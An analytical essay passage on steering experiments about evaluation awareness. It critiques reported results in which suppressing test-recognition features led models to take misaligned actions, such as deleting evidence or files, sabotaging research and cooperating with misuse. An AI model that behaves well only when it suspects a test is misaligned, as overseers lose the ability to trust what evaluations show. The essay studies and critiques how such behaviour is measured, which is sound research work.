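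They object that success on a proxy task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Suppose the politeness of a reply depends on component a in English and on a − b in German. The table shows the effect of two vectors.

| Vector | Change in a and b | Change in politeness, English | Change in politeness, German |
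|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

A proxy task in English cannot distinguish the vectors, but only v works in German. Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures in practice, such as edits to a model's factual knowledge that revert when the question is paraphrased and probes that fail on new kinds of text.

A pragmatist can answer that the German questions are just a better proxy task. This is right wherever researchers can test the conditions of actual use. Thinking about alternative explanations helps them decide which conditions to add, but it doesn't change the test itself. Identifiability theorems don't remove the need for this test, because their own assumptions may fail in deployment. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that recovering a unique feature does not show that the model computes with it.

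The causal argument is strongest when nobody can test the conditions that matter. For example, developers want to know how a model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested, but every proxy task they give it is itself a test.

### A claim about evaluation awareness

Anthropic has tried to answer this question by steering. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on safety testing, describes an experiment on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. In 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit unethical actions, such as deleting evidence, the model took no misaligned actions. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, its output included a statement that the scenario looked like a test. Good behaviour that depends on this recognition might disappear in real use.

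The researchers chose 14 vectors they suspected of supporting evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, for example one that described the assistant as "undergoing testing" and one that described an ordinary conversation. They steered against one vector at a time, at every token position.

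Anthropic calls this inhibiting the representation, a phrase that could suggest removing it. The edit shifted the activations in the opposite direction, so the prompt could still influence the component. This shift may also have pushed the component below any value it has in a real conversation.

All 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Some raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5%, with a maximum of 8–9%, while others left it at zero. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of a test less and produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

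The effect depended on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the edits changed the outcome in one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero, although the model had mentioned a test in only 10% of those before the edits. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to the same edits. In 50 longer simulated conversations, several vectors increased worrying behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features.

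Anthropic concluded that the model's avoidance of misaligned behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". The table distinguishes that conclusion from weaker and stronger claims.

| Claim | Does the experiment support it? |
|---|---|
| Steering against some of these vectors raised misaligned actions from 0 to as much as 8–9% in 100 scenarios. | Yes. |
| The effect depends on the direction. | Yes for the features. The paired-prompt vectors had various lengths, so the random features were not a matching control for them. |
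| The vectors stand for evaluation awareness. | Partly. Mentions of a test fell, but many of the labels concern fiction or suspicion in general. |
| The unedited model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. | It is a plausible explanation, with several others still standing. |
| The model would misbehave in 8–9% of such situations in real use. | No. |

The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, measured at a strength the researchers had tuned to make effects visible. Repeating the best edit on new scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

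Anthropic discusses other explanations, including that the edit might have weakened the model's reasoning or that the vectors might contain information about ethical behaviour as well as about tests. It thinks the second is unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Mentioning the test may itself influence what the model writes next. In one scenario, however, the unedited model didn't mention a test but still refused to delete files, while the edited model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test may have played a role.

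Suspicion could also be useful outside tests. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibition modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic considered two interpretations. The model might cooperate with misuse more often in realistic conditions than in tests. Or asking whether it is in a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would apply in real use.

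Researchers could try to test whether the edit only removes the model's recognition of a test or also damages its ability to notice misuse. They could replay real conversations in which users attempted misuse, choosing those where the components for evaluation awareness are already low. The edit should change little there if it only removes recognition of a test, but cooperation should rise there too if it damages the model's ability to notice misuse. Researchers could also set each component to its average in real conversations, instead of subtracting an arbitrary amount. This would come closer to showing how the model behaves when it has no particular reason to suspect a test.

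A null result would also need careful wording, because unchanged behaviour could simply mean that the edit left the model's awareness of being tested in place. In Opus 4.6, steering made the model mention tests less often but had less effect on its unspoken awareness.

Anthropic included the inhibition experiment again in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, it wrote that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". "Modest" is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the edit, the scenarios and the result for random directions.

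*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported a high score for evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic's card for giving little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge assigns the score after an investigator has examined the transcript with interpretability tools, and a high score is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped "a substantive choice". That is a causal claim, but unless the investigator also edits the activations and reruns the transcript, the evidence is only that signs of awareness appeared alongside the choice.
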